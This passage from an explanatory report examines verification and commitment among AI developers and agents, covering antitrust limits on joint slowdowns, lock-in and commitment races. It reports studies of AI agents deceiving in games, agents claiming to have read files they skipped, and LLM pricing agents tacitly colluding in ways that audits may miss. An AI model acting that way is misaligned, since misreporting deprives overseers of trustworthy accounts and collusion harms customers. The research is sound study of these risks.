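The exact rates probably won't carry over to other settings, because they depend heavily on the instructions. MixTalk told senders to persuade, and Four Bridges told agents to maximize their score. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets in which expert sellers knew more than buyers. Repeated trading achieved about 31% of the possible gains on average, but 88% when prompts told agents to value overall efficiency. A firm's choice of instructions could therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

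Agents may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents communicated differently when told about the experiment, but telling them to be strategic made little difference. Taylor and Bergen (2025) point out in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* that models have probably seen similar games, and strategies for them, in their training data.

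Newer models have replaced most of those tested. MixTalk and the audit experiment used models from 2025, and the cheap-talk experiment used small models that were already old. Four Bridges tested the most recent models, but GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 have since replaced several of them. There is no clear reason to expect the successors to be more honest, because the more capable models within each family in Four Bridges were no less deceptive than the weaker ones.

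*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested these newer models, though not for lying. When every agent in an auction could see the others' exact values and costs, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when agents knew only how the others ranked. The agents used the exact information to demand better prices, and trades fell through. In a different trading game, exact information hurt GPT-6 Sol but helped Claude Sonnet 5, so a firm can't safely predict one model's response from another's.

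The best evidence that agents make unreliable claims outside games comes from ordinary office work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. An employer could easily catch this by comparing the report with a log of the files the agent opened.

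Firms and governments also have protections that these agents lacked. They can check a partner's record, consult specialists and take days to decide, and a firm can sue a partner that lies. But their agents will negotiate over much larger stakes, and there may be no court that can punish a rival government for lying. None of these experiments tested agents under these conditions.

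## Does better verification also help firms and AI agents collude?

If AI agents and the firms that use them could check more of each other's claims, they could make more deals, including collusive deals, which harm outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes collusion as a failure that arises where people don't want AI agents to cooperate, such as in markets.

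The usual example of collusion is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly cutting its price, just as a developer can gain by secretly speeding up during an agreed slowdown. Both agreements last only if members can find out who is cheating. But a cartel makes customers pay more, while a slowdown may protect people from an accident. One agreement can do both, for example if developers delay a dangerous model and charge more for their old ones in the meantime.

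### How quickly must a cartel catch cheats?

In the standard calculation, two firms share a monopoly profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/2. A firm that secretly undercuts the other takes the whole profit for L periods, until its rival finds out. After that they compete so hard that neither makes any profit. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Colluding forever is worth (1/2)/(1 − δ) to each firm, and cheating is worth (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds if

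δ^L ≥ 1/2.

With n firms, each gets only 1/n by colluding, so the right-hand side becomes 1 − 1/n. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which collusion holds.

| Periods before rivals find out (L) | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The discount factor, δ, depends on interest rates, but it is also lower when the market is more likely to change so much that the cartel's profits disappear. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of this each month. Ignoring interest, δ is then 0.9, and two firms can collude only if they catch cheating within six months. If the chance is 1%, they can collude even if detection takes five years. Slow detection therefore protects customers much better in a fast-changing market, as AI is now, than in a stable one.

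The condition does not depend on whether outsiders gain or lose. Faster detection would similarly help two developers who share the benefits of a safer pace, as in the models of pacing described earlier.

Some cheating may also escape notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a seller whose rival detects a price cut with probability ρ in each period. With the profits used here, the paper's formula gives a minimum discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ). This is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if ρ is 50%, and 0.91 if ρ is 10%.

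### Does more information always help a cartel?

Cartels can benefit even from information that nobody can check. Awaya and Krishna (2016) show that firms unable to see each other's prices or sales may collude better if they tell each other what they sold.

In an invented example of this, two firms have agreed on a price. When both charge it, their monthly sales are either both good or both bad, with equal probability. At the end of each month, they report their sales simultaneously. Honest reports then always match, and a firm that has kept to the price has no reason to lie, because a mismatch would start a price war.

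Suppose one firm secretly cuts its price. It then always has a good month, while its rival's chance of one falls from 50% to 40%. The rival can't infer much from one bad month. But the cheating firm no longer knows what its rival will report. Its best guess is "bad", which is wrong 40% of the time, so it faces a 40% chance of exposure each month. A ban on sharing verified sales data would not prevent this kind of detection, because the reports are unverified (cheap talk).

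Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) show that more information can also make collusion harder, by helping a firm choose when and where to cheat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm gains 10 by invading its rival's market in a busy month and 2 in a quiet one, and that the price war afterwards costs it 7. If both kinds of month are equally likely and the firm can't tell which it is in, it expects to gain only 6 from invading, so it stays out. If it can tell, it waits for a busy month and invades.

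The same could happen to a safety agreement. A developer that saw its rivals' training schedules might speed up just after they had committed their computers to other work. It would learn much less about timing from an auditor who reported only whether everyone was complying.

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that transparency helps cartels for a different reason, by making it easier to compute whether a firm has cheated. In the model, firms see each other's prices and sales but not the underlying state of demand. To tell whether a firm is cheating or responding honestly to a change in demand, they may have to search through a vast number of possible states. Maymin proves that the hardest cases of this problem are intractable if P ≠ NP, meaning if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. More precise data rule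 out more states and so shorten the search. Maymin concludes that mandatory price reporting could raise prices, and that AI will help firms collude by giving them more computing ability.

This theoretical argument assumes that cheating in real markets is so hard to detect that no fast method does noticeably better than chance. Maymin argues that this is true of almost all markets, but real cartels can choose simple rules. If members agree on one fixed price and can see each other's prices, they can easily spot a cheat. Maymin also shows that firms can partly collude with a method that detects cheating only somewhat better than chance. Computational difficulty may therefore not protect customers much in practice, even without AI. The prediction that transparency helps cartels also leaves out the effect that Sugaya and Wolitzky found.

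### Do AI pricing agents collude?

Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms agree on prices, from tacit collusion, in which each firm independently learns that it pays to keep prices high. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, review evidence that pricing software can collude tacitly. In one study of German petrol stations, where two stations competed, margins rose 28% when both adopted such software. But they note that researchers still dispute how serious the threat is elsewhere, partly because many simulations use a learning method that few firms are known to use.

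Recent experiments use language models instead. Keppo and colleagues had copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model set prices in a simulated market for up to 1,000 rounds, and ran each version of the experiment ten times. They prompted some agents to value future profits and others to consider only the current round. The agents could not talk to each other.

Two patient agents charged $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and close to the monopoly price of $1.92. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price. A patient agent charged less against an impatient agent than against another patient one, and the average price in that mixed pairing was 10% above the competitive level.

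In the version closest to a test of verification, two patient agents competed, but only one could see the other's past prices. Prices were only 7% above the competitive level. This fits the theory, since an agent risks less by cutting its prices if its rival can't see them. But no version hid past prices from both agents, so prices might have fallen because the agents differed rather than because one had less information.

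Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three agents, 11% for four and 3% for five. These figures all use the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high for a larger market. With four sellers and the same demand, the competitive price is about $1.33, so the four agents were about 23% above it. Larger groups did take longer to settle on a price. Four agents took 542 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled.

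#### Markets with different models

Real firms will often use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Lee put four sellers run by cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a similar market for 200 rounds. Every agent could see all four sellers' prices from the previous 20 rounds. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times and measured profits in the last 50 rounds on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations.

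| Sellers | Average profit score | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

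The GPT agents' low profits did not help customers. In 14 of 20 runs, the agents' prices drifted far above the monopoly price, and many customers bought nothing as a result.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the uniform markets, while markets with two Gemini agents tended to be more collusive than the same models on their own. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and the market usually settled before competition had brought prices down far.

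When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices high but DeepSeek profited more. DeepSeek charged about six cents less and scored 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. A regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained relatively little.

#### What the experiments leave open

These repeated-pricing experiments show that agents can keep prices high without messages or proof. They also show that seeing rivals' prices isn't enough for collusion, since all of Lee's agents had the same information but behaved very differently. The results don't directly show what verified disclosure would do, because none of the agents could prove anything about its costs or plans, or bind itself to a future price.

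Verified plans could plausibly make collusion easier. If agents could prove what they would charge next month, their rivals would know about a price cut before it happened. If they could also make binding conditional commitments, the commitment theorem described earlier would apply to agreements that leave customers worse off as well as to agreements that prevent wars. Nobody has tested this with language models in a market.

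The evidence conflicts on whether telling AI agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions not to collude. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion and a prohibition in the prompt did not. A firm that wants to avoid collusion should probably not rely on the prompt alone.

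### Do antitrust rules stop developers from slowing down together?

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed slower AI development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Subscribers to their chatbots sued six days later. The plaintiffs call the slowdown an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

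The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements between firms that restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including many agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks a lot like one of these, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Plaintiffs still have to show there was an agreement, and four public statements on the same day may not be enough.

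Developers might reply that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe. Even so, a company's lawyers may advise against pausing, because the company could face years of litigation and triple damages.

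According to the theory of verification, a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish violations. But Felstead points out that these same steps help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

#### What is the official position?

The US government has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. In September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's response, as reported in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, implies that the companies want to keep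 out competitors.

Clearer guidance seems more likely than an exemption from antitrust law. By June, the FTC and the Justice Department had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked for protection for work on AI safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

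Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a binding joint slowdown, but probably a much smaller one to sharing safety findings. A developer can tell its rivals how to stop a model from deceiving its users without revealing its next model's release date or price. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But fear of liability can discourage even lawful cooperation, as Felstead had argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). It is hard to tell how much cooperation this fear has discouraged, because companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate.

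### What should rivals be able to see?

A safety agreement requires prompt information about training and risk, while a cartel requires information about prices, sales and release plans. The two overlap, since a training schedule also gives some indication of the release date, but an outside body could keep most of the commercial information from rivals.

The table compares four designs. The ratings of legal risk follow Felstead, and the others are judgments based on the theory above.

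| Design | What rivals learn | Help to a safety agreement | Help to a cartel | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone when to pause | Whatever it publishes | Little | Little, unless it publishes future prices | Low |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | Whether a model failed a test and its developer has paused | Large, if the auditor can see internal models | Small, if the auditor keeps commercial plans secret | Moderate |
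| Developers agree to pause and show each other their plans | Training schedules, release dates and perhaps prices | Large | Large | High |
| A law requires a pause and a regulator checks | Whether each developer is complying | Large | Small | Very low |

In the version with a shared auditor, one developer's failed test can still stop its rivals' work on similar models, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a joint restraint. A law would largely remove this problem, because obeying it is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

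Exchanging information through an intermediary can still be harmful. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over the sharing of information through a common provider. An AI safety auditor could become a similar channel if it passed one developer's release dates to another, even as advice.

Developers could also misuse an honest auditor by setting the limit themselves. They might agree to move more slowly than safety requires, to save money or protect sales of existing models, and the auditor would help enforce the agreement. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the companies' profits should set the limit, tie it to a specific danger, and lift it once developers have dealt with that danger.

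Auditors could also look for collusion directly. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes querying a pricing program for its response to every combination of recent prices. In a typical collusive pattern, a price cut leads to a period of low prices before both sellers return to the high price. Competing programs usually go straight to the competitive price. The auditor can look for the collusive pattern without knowing demand, costs or past prices, and without telling rivals anything.

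In tests on 1,800 pairs of simple learning programs, the three most useful measures had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the programs' profits were. The method misses collusion that relies on permanent punishment, because the program never returns to the high price. Language models would be even harder to audit this way, since they can answer the same question differently each time. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini rarely retaliated once prices had settled, cutting their own price after only about a fifth of new undercuts. An auditor looking for punishment might therefore clear these two models, even though they colluded the most.

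## Could verifiable commitments lock in a bad arrangement?

Cartels often collapse because their members cheat or change their minds. If members could prove that they had bound themselves, cartels would last longer, and so would any other agreement that turned out to be a mistake. The result could be lock-in, where an arrangement becomes very hard to change even if the people living under it come to want something else.

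Verifiable commitments could lock in a bad arrangement in three ways. A binding deal may outlast the reasons for it. Parties may commit before they understand the consequences, because each wants to commit first. Early decisions about how to build and regulate AI may also limit what anyone can check later. Most of the evidence on these dangers is theoretical.

### Deals that outlast their reasons

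Institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors read the old rules differently. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could remove both sources of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and use digital error correction to repair any damage. AI systems could then interpret and enforce those goals, and if one drifted, the institution could replace it with a copy of the original. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as final.

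Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself.

This is a claim about what is possible, and it faces several objections. Developers can't yet write an AI system's goals into a separate file and protect that file from change. If a system's goals are mixed up with everything else it has learned, they may change as it learns more. Copies of the original would help detect such changes, but the copies might handle new situations badly.

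Rivals could also disrupt the institution. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether values would still persist if several AI institutions had conflicting ones. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this problem by assuming that most of the world's powers agree. A deal between two AI companies would fall far short of that condition, since a government could overrule it.

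Even so, a bad deal could do great damage in far less than a million years. In the commitment theorem described earlier, devices that punish anyone who leaves can hold all players to an outcome they all dislike.

#### What is it worth to be able to stop?

In an invented example, two governments are considering a deal that is worth 10 to them if it is sound and −30 if it rests on a mistake, such as a wrong estimate of some danger. The chance of a mistake is 20%. If they can never end the deal, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If they can end it as soon as they discover a mistake, and lose nothing before then, it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

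The governments may find it harder to agree on a deal they can end, because each has less reason to trust the other to stay in it. But if they would certainly agree on the irrevocable deal, the revocable one is better whenever the chance that they agree on it is above one quarter. The table shows what happens if revocation works less well. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption.

| Deal | Average value if concluded | Chance of being concluded that makes it as good as the irrevocable deal |
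|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | 2 | – |
| Revocable, and the parties discover every mistake in time | 8 | 25% |
| They lose 10 before they discover a mistake | 6 | 33% |
| They discover only half of mistakes | 5 | 40% |
| One party abandons half of sound deals at once | 4 | 50% |

The case for revocability is much weaker when mistakes are rare. If the chance of a mistake were 2%, the irrevocable deal would be worth 9.2 and the revocable one 9.8, so the revocable deal would need about a 94% chance of being concluded to be as good a choice. Some promises are also useless unless they are permanent. In the earlier example of a declining state and its rising rival, the rival could prevent a war only with a promise that it couldn't take back once it became stronger.

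### Racing to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. AI safety researchers call this kind of contest a commitment race.

AI agents may be especially prone to such races if they can bind themselves quickly and prove it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, suggests that AI agents might deploy subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. It warns that several parties could use such subagents to lock in incompatible demands.

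#### How proof helps extortion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extortionist demands 3 from a target and threatens to do 5 worth of damage, though it would lose 2 by doing so. If neither side can commit, the target refuses, because it knows the extortionist would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If the extortionist can prove that it has bound itself to carry out the threat, the target does better to give up 3 than to lose 5.

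Targets can respond by binding themselves never to pay. An extortionist that sees this before making its own commitment has no reason to threaten them. But if it must commit before it knows which targets are bound, and a share r of them will refuse, it expects to gain 3(1 − r) − 2r from each threat, which is positive as long as r is below 60%. If r is 40%, the extortionist still expects to gain, but four in ten threats are refused, and each refusal leaves the two sides with a combined loss of 7. These losses did not occur when nobody could commit, because threats were empty.

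In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton similarly warns that more credible commitments could encourage threats and increase total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate some causes of war.

#### Programs that renegotiate

Demands can clash even when each side can read the other's commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. The third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing.

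An assistant that accepts the other's favorite slot gets a payoff of 1. It does better on average by insisting on its own slot if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to give way. If both assistants think this, both insist and no meeting takes place.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate in such cases. The programs first work out the outcome of their original demands. If it is wasteful, each program names a set of better outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the original demands stand. In the example, both assistants could accept the third slot and get 1 each instead of nothing.

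Willingness to renegotiate need not weaken a player's bargaining position, because its program still makes the original demand and accepts something else only if that demand would lead to waste. The proof assumes that other players won't punish this willingness. That assumption seems the most likely to fail in practice, since a tough negotiator may insist more firmly against anyone who has a fallback.

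DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no player loses by using a program of this kind. If all players use one, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least, where an outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They also show that the method can't guarantee more.

The guarantee can be quite weak. If two sides are dividing 10 and any split is possible, each side's least favorite efficient outcome is the one where it gets nothing. So both could end up with nothing, though that is still much better than a war in which each side loses 5.

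Renegotiation also has to be available before the parties make commitments that rule it out. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people supervising them might lock in such commitments. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which parties whose commitments clash move to a second bargaining procedure, then to a third if they clash again, and so on. Improvements can also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study players who commit to let the outcome of a substitute game decide what they do in the real one. In some of their settings, even determining whether an arrangement exists that would leave nobody worse off is computationally hard.

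#### Other defenses against commitment races

An agent can also make unfair demands unprofitable without refusing all of them. Clifton mentions a solution by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one considers $5 each to be fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns just under $5 on average, so committing to it early brings no advantage. If the two sincerely disagree about what is fair, their talks fail about one time in six instead of every time.

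Another approach is to make threats less harmful without trying to prevent them. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about stopping the competitor from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but Bob loses nothing if the competitor carries out that threat.

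*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with language models in 101 scenarios. Additional training and a three-step procedure both worked much better than a simple prompt. In the three-step procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so current models may do better.

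Surrogate goals work only if the competitor believes that the agent has them. Otherwise, the competitor will keep threatening Bob with the advertisements. Verification can therefore make extortion less harmful as well as more credible.

Some people expect highly capable AI to avoid commitment races altogether. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest claim that remains is that the method may stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

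### Systems that can't prove anything later

Clifton gives three reasons why advanced AI systems might be unable to make the proofs that would keep them at peace. Building a more transparent system may take so long that its owner falls dangerously far behind. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design transparent successors or inspect one another. And some facts may be too complex to prove. For example, learning how willing a very complex system is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of it.

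Because of the first reason, a temporary race can have permanent effects. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agreement will become possible in a few years. The agreement would be worth 8 to the developer, but only if inspectors could check its data centers. Installing the equipment for these checks from the start costs 2, which is less than the expected benefit of 2.4 (30% of 8). If a race makes delay more expensive and raises this cost to 3, the developer leaves the equipment out. Adding it later would cost 10, which is more than the agreement is worth, so the developer will turn the agreement down if it becomes possible.

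Developers also consider only their own benefit from the agreement, although their rivals and the public would gain too. This gives governments a reason to require or subsidize inspection equipment before they know what they will want to inspect.

Some evidence can't be created later. A developer that keeps no record of a training run may never be able to prove what data it used. A developer could cheaply preserve the option of proving this later by storing its records and publishing a cryptographic hash of them, as Anthropic did with its findings about software flaws. The hash wouldn't show that the records were complete or accurate.

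### When rules reward only what inspectors can measure

Early rules also affect which kinds of safety work developers do. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how rewards for one task can draw effort away from others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for instance, may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. When an important task is hard to measure, the best contract may reward the measurable ones only weakly, or even pay a fixed wage.

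The same could happen in AI safety. Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers, and m researchers working on a problem produce 2√m units of safety. Five work on hacking risks, which inspectors can test, and five work on subtle deception, which they can't. Together they produce 8.9 units. If a new rule rewards good results on the hacking test, the developer may move four researchers from deception to hacking risks. Measured safety would then rise from 4.5 to 6, but total safety would fall from 8.9 to 8.

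The rule would still help if it led the developer to hire more researchers. Without the rule, a developer with only two researchers on each problem would have produced 5.7 units, so even nine on hacking and one on deception would be an improvement. Whether a measurable rule does harm depends, then, on where the extra effort comes from. For example, Anthropic objected to a limit based on perplexity partly because it expected developers to shift toward a training method that the measure largely misses.

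Such a rule can become hard to replace. Auditors invest in the test, developers organize their work around it, and the companies that do best on it have a reason to defend it. Researchers may also stop developing ways to measure the neglected risks if no regulator will use the results.

### How a population can settle into too little checking

Even when people can check claims, they may stop doing so. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who can either verify what an AI system tells them or accept it with little scrutiny. Accepting it saves effort, but undetected errors then spread to everyone. Users are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted not to check.

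Hila gives the value of a way of working as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who work that way, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. For unchecked delegation, P eventually falls as n grows, because errors accumulate and people lose the ability to spot them.

This example applies the same equation to checking, with invented numbers. Let n be the share of people who delegate without checking. Their effort is 0.25, and the quality of their results falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as n rises from 0 to 1. Checking takes an effort of 0.5 and always gives a quality of 0.9. The benefit r is 0.8.

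If everyone checks, each person gets 0.9/0.5 + 0.8 = 2.6. One person who stops checking gets 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, so others stop too. Once nobody checks, each gets 0.4/0.25 + 0.8 = 2.4, and one person who starts checking again gets only 1.8. At this stage, an institution could still solve the problem by setting a penalty above 0.6 for unchecked work. Everyone would then check, and all would be better off.

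The situation gets worse if people then lose the skills they need for checking. Suppose this raises the effort of checking from 0.5 to 0.75. If everyone resumed checking, each would now get 2.0, compared with 2.4 without checking. Even people who could act together would have no immediate reason to resume, because they would have to accept losses while they rebuilt their skills.

Hila calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in" and describes two better ones. In one, a minority of people who care about accuracy keep checking. In the other, institutions require people to document where their results came from. The model is conceptual and uses no data, so it doesn't show which outcome is most likely. It concerns individual users, but a similar process could affect regulators that relied on AI agents to review developers' safety claims. Those regulators might not notice when agents left required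 files unread, as some did in an earlier experiment.

### What would keep an agreement open to change?

Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard, but they can weaken an agreement. In the earlier example of an AI agreement, a state got 3 if both complied, 5 if it cheated undetected and 1 if both raced. Suppose it gets these payoffs every year, inspectors report any cheating at the end of the year, and the states then race forever. Complying brings 2 more than racing in each year that the agreement lasts, while cheating brings 4 more, but only once. If the agreement expires every k years, states comply as long as the chance of renewal is at least

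1/(k + 1).

That is 50% for one-year terms and 17% for five-year terms. A longer term therefore makes states more likely to comply, but it could also keep them in a mistaken agreement for up to five years. If they knew the current term was the last, both would cheat in its final year. If they knew in advance how many times they would renew a one-year agreement, in theory they would cheat from the start.

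A review clause avoids a fixed end date but makes change less certain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had both a fixed term and regular reviews. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They still review it every five years but have never amended it. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

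An exit clause in an AI agreement would need a notice period long enough for the other parties to respond before the departing one gained a dangerous lead. The agreement could also require evidence of a good reason to leave, which would stop some parties from abandoning a sound deal. But if it accepted only reasons that inspectors could confirm, members might have to stay when the real problem was one that nobody could measure.

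None of these clauses helps much if the agreement suits its members and harms everyone else. Cartel members have no reason to invoke a review. Outsiders therefore need standing, a recognized right to challenge the agreement, as customers can in an antitrust court. But each outsider with the power to end an agreement makes it less reliable. If five outsiders each had a 5% chance of wrongly ending a sound agreement in a given year, it would have a 77% chance of surviving that year. Giving outsiders the right to demand an independent review would reduce the agreement's credibility less than letting them end it.

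Hammond and colleagues suggest research on keeping humans in the loop and limiting the power to commit when AI systems carry out commitments automatically. Letting a person cancel commitments makes extortion less convincing, but it can also weaken useful promises. Designers could let a person cancel a punishment but not take back a promised payment. This would protect against some disastrous mistakes but would also weaken agreements that rely on punishment to deter cheating.

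Parties could also keep inspection in place for longer than the limits it helps enforce. Limits on training depend on uncertain estimates of danger, so it makes sense for them to expire every few years. Records and monitoring equipment are useful under many different limits. If they stayed in place after a limit lapsed, each side could still see what the other was doing, which would make it easier to agree on a better limit.
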